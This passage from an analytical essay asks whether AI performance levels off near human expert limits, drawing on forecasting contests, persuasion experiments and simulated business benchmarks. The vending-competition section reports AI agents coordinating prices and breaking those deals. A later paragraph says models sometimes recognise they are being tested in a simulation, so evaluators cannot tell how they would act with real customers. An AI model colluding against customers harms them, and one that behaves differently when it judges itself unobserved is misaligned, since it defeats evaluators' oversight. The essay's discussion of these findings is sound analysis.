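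François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, makes a more general claim in posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, more work barely changes it. The analogy illustrates flat returns well, but we would still need evidence of how close intelligence is to that point now.

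### The case for room above human experts

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, makes a more detailed case about forecasting. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people, and a 30% chance that they will level off at or slightly above the human level.

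Alexander is responding to Daniel Reeves, who coauthored a 2010 study of forecasts of sports results and film revenues. In the study, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models. Reeves takes this to suggest that the simple models may already be close to the best possible.

The disagreement is hard to settle because part of every forecaster's error is unavoidable. The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, so lower is better. If f is the forecast and p is the event's chance given everything the forecaster could know, then

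expected Brier score = average of (f − p)² + average of p(1 − p).

Skill can remove only the part of a forecaster's error that comes from misjudging the probability. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.22, and a perfect forecast of 70% still has an expected score of 0.21. Nobody knows the true probability of real events, so nobody can directly measure how much of the experts' error is avoidable.

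Alexander argues that sports are a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, prediction markets beat a 50% guess by about 0.04 Brier points. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most of the questions he considers are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat a 50% guess by 0.13 points.

He estimates how much further AI could go by analogy with earlier advances. His scale puts professional human forecasters at 35, the best human team between 40 and 50, and perfect foresight at 100. The last column shows the average probability the AI would give to events that do happen, when a prediction market puts them at 50%.

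| If AI's lead over the best people matched the lead of | AI's highest score | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The best human team over ordinary top forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

None of these figures is a bound on V*. The chess comparison is the weakest, because chess involves no chance, so we can't infer much about how predictable elections are from how far people fall short of perfect chess. Alexander's estimates imply a gain of only 4 to 12 percentage points over the market. He considers that valuable, but someone else could accept the same numbers and say that AI would not "meaningfully" outperform people.

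### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expert persuaders are near the limit of persuasion, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

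| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems still changed opinions by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did, so the debaters were below the ceiling set by the environment.

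Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed how they had done and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved by 1.0 point, which was too small a gain to distinguish from chance, whereas Go professionals improved after they got access to superhuman programs.

The AI systems' main advantage was speed. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held them to roughly human length and speed, the AI systems tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

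This tie gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view some support. Trained people may be close to the limit of what anyone can do with short, slow messages. But the AI still relied on giving a lot of information, and another strategy might work better in 50 words. Whether writing speed counts as intelligence is partly a matter of definition. V* includes policies that write faster than any person, so people's slower writing counts as a limit of the human players.

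Further gains from speed may be harder to get. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version, and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Across the study's conditions, persuasion rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that pattern continued, another threefold increase would add about 4 more points, but it would require more than 110 claims in one conversation, and few people would read them all. The pattern is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the whole difference.

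Most of the persuasive effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by only 1.5 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

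These results contradict the broad idea that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations with strangers. They don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's specific prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interest. Changing an opinion isn't acting against one's own interest, and someone who gives a few pence to a charity may be glad to have done so. The human persuaders also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are most confident in their prediction for teams of people with tools.

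### Forecasting after AI caught up

In forecasting, AI has caught up with strong human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.3 in spring 2026, and by 0.3 in summer 2026.

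The earlier deficit therefore came from the agent. It's less clear whether the bots have now reached a ceiling. The change between the last two contests was too small to distinguish from chance, as we would expect if people and machines were both near the ceiling. But an AI that will eventually be far better than people also has to pass through the human level, and two contests are too few to show that it has stopped there. The reported significance test implies a standard error of about 3 points for the summer result, so either side could really have been ahead by 6 points.

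The score also measures only the gap between the teams, so it stays the same if both improve by the same amount. This could happen if human forecasters use AI to do more of their research. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that some already do.

The same article reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In the previous cup, the best AI had come third, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described people and machines as statistically tied. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, though, and the cup doesn't test forecasts of events years away.

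A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the new systems answered different questions. The institute therefore compared them using a statistical adjustment, which it notes becomes less reliable over time.

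In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls for a contest in which AI and human forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's client work, though the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection to comparing forecasts on different questions is sound.

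Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still stood at the end of 2026, because none of these contests showed AI meaningfully outperforming a trained human team at forecasting geopolitical events. But parity doesn't confirm their explanation that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. The evidence would be stronger if AI improved a great deal at other tasks over several years while its forecasts, scored against events rather than against people, stayed about as accurate as the best human teams' are now.

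### How a small improvement can win a contest

Even when people are close to the limit of a task, a small improvement can be very valuable to someone who is competing. In the invented farming economy, an agent that earned 90 could gain only one more point. Suppose a town gives a contract each year to whichever of two farms has the higher income that year. One farm averages 90 and the other 91, and both incomes vary randomly.

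How often the better farm wins depends on how much incomes vary. We can also express its advantage as an Elo lead, on the scale we used for Hex, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Standard deviation of each farm's income | Better farm wins | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | About 40 |
| 1 | 76% | About 200 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | About 1,050 |

The better farm earns about 1% more in every row. When luck matters little, that 1% is enough for it to win almost every contract. If the other farm catches up, each wins half the time again, although total income is slightly higher. We can therefore use a large Elo lead to predict who is likely to win, but not how much more the winner produces.

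The same is true of forecasting. When an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 60% has a Brier score only 0.01 worse on average than one who says 70%. But if a prediction market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 when the event happens, someone who knows the true chance can expect a profit of 10 cents, or 17% of the price. That money comes from other traders. Once enough of them know the true chance, the price rises to 70 cents and the profit disappears.

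Hindustan Times reports that a developer of the AI forecaster Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what most good forecasters could earn. Another AI forecasting company, FutureSearch, made 6% on $100,000 in about three months. Even a reliable profit would show only that the company knew more than the people it bet against, who may have been far from the limit of what can be predicted.

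### Competing for the same customers

Vending-Bench Arena adds this kind of competition to the vending-machine business in Vending-Bench 2. Each agent runs its own machine and competes with the others for the same customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. The agents began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

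A simplified example shows why an agent might break such a deal. Three machines sell the same drink to 90 customers a day, and each drink costs $1 to stock. Customers always buy from the cheapest machine and split equally between machines that tie for the lowest price.

| Prices | Profit of one machine | Profit of each rival | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $3.00 | $60 | $60 | $180 |
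| One charges $2.90, its rivals $3.00 | $171 | $0 | $171 |
| All charge $1.10 | $3 | $3 | $9 |

One agent nearly triples its profit by cutting its price by 10 cents, while total profit falls slightly. If its rivals respond and the price war continues, all three earn almost nothing. Agents that choose prices more skilfully could therefore end up with lower balances than less skilled ones. Customers would save money, but the balances don't include those savings.

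An agent's environment ceiling in the Arena depends on its rivals, just as it does in a two-player game. V* is much greater against rivals who keep to a high price than against rivals who undercut every offer. If balances levelled off as all the models improved, we would need to test a new model against the same older rivals before concluding that the extra skill had no effect. A high balance could also come from successful collusion, which helps the agents at their customers' expense.

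The size of the advantage in the Arena is uncertain. Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance there, $11,182, but that is also its exact score on Vending-Bench 2, where it has no competitors. Vending Times may have confused the two tests, so the figure is poor evidence of how much a better agent gains from competition.

### From a simulation to the world

In a simulation, the designers decide how much better play can earn. The customer groups in CEO-Bench can run out because Chen and colleagues wrote a formula that reduces demand as the company grows. Vending-Bench 2 gives the agent one machine. If agents reached V* there, we would know that one simulated machine could earn no more. A real business owner could buy another machine, move to a busier street or start selling something else. Amodei expects intelligence to find such ways around a limit, but a simulation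 can rule them out by not including the necessary actions.

A simulation can also overstate the returns to intelligence by leaving out obstacles. In Factorio, a player can keep turning goods into new machines without having to train workers, get permits or wait for customers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity in real factories, because owners had to redesign them around the new technology. An agent that doubled its output every hour in Factorio would be good at planning factories, but waiting for permits could still delay it in the real world.

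Before applying a result outside the simulation, researchers would need to identify what limits the score and check whether the real task has the same limit. For a vending machine, they could measure how real customers respond to prices. They could also run the same agents in both settings. If a new agent earned twice as much as an old one in the simulation but only 5% more from a real machine, the simulation would be missing something that matters in the real business.

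Andon Labs has begun running real businesses with AI agents, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. One reason, according to notes on a talk by its cofounder Lukas Petersson published by AI Engineer (2026), is that models sometimes recognize that they are in a simulation, and evaluators then can't tell whether those models would treat real customers the same way. Real businesses avoid that problem but are much harder to use as experiments, because researchers can't replay the same year in the same shop with a different model and don't know the shop's V*.

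Tests with real people or real events are more realistic, but researchers still choose the conditions. A forecasting contest about evenly matched sports teams would probably reach a plateau sooner than one about geopolitics, even with the same forecasters. In the persuasion experiments, participants were paid to take part in a long conversation. A more persuasive AI would change few votes if most voters closed the chat after one message. Hackenburg and colleagues note that outside such a study, the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan similarly argues that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product built with it is useful.
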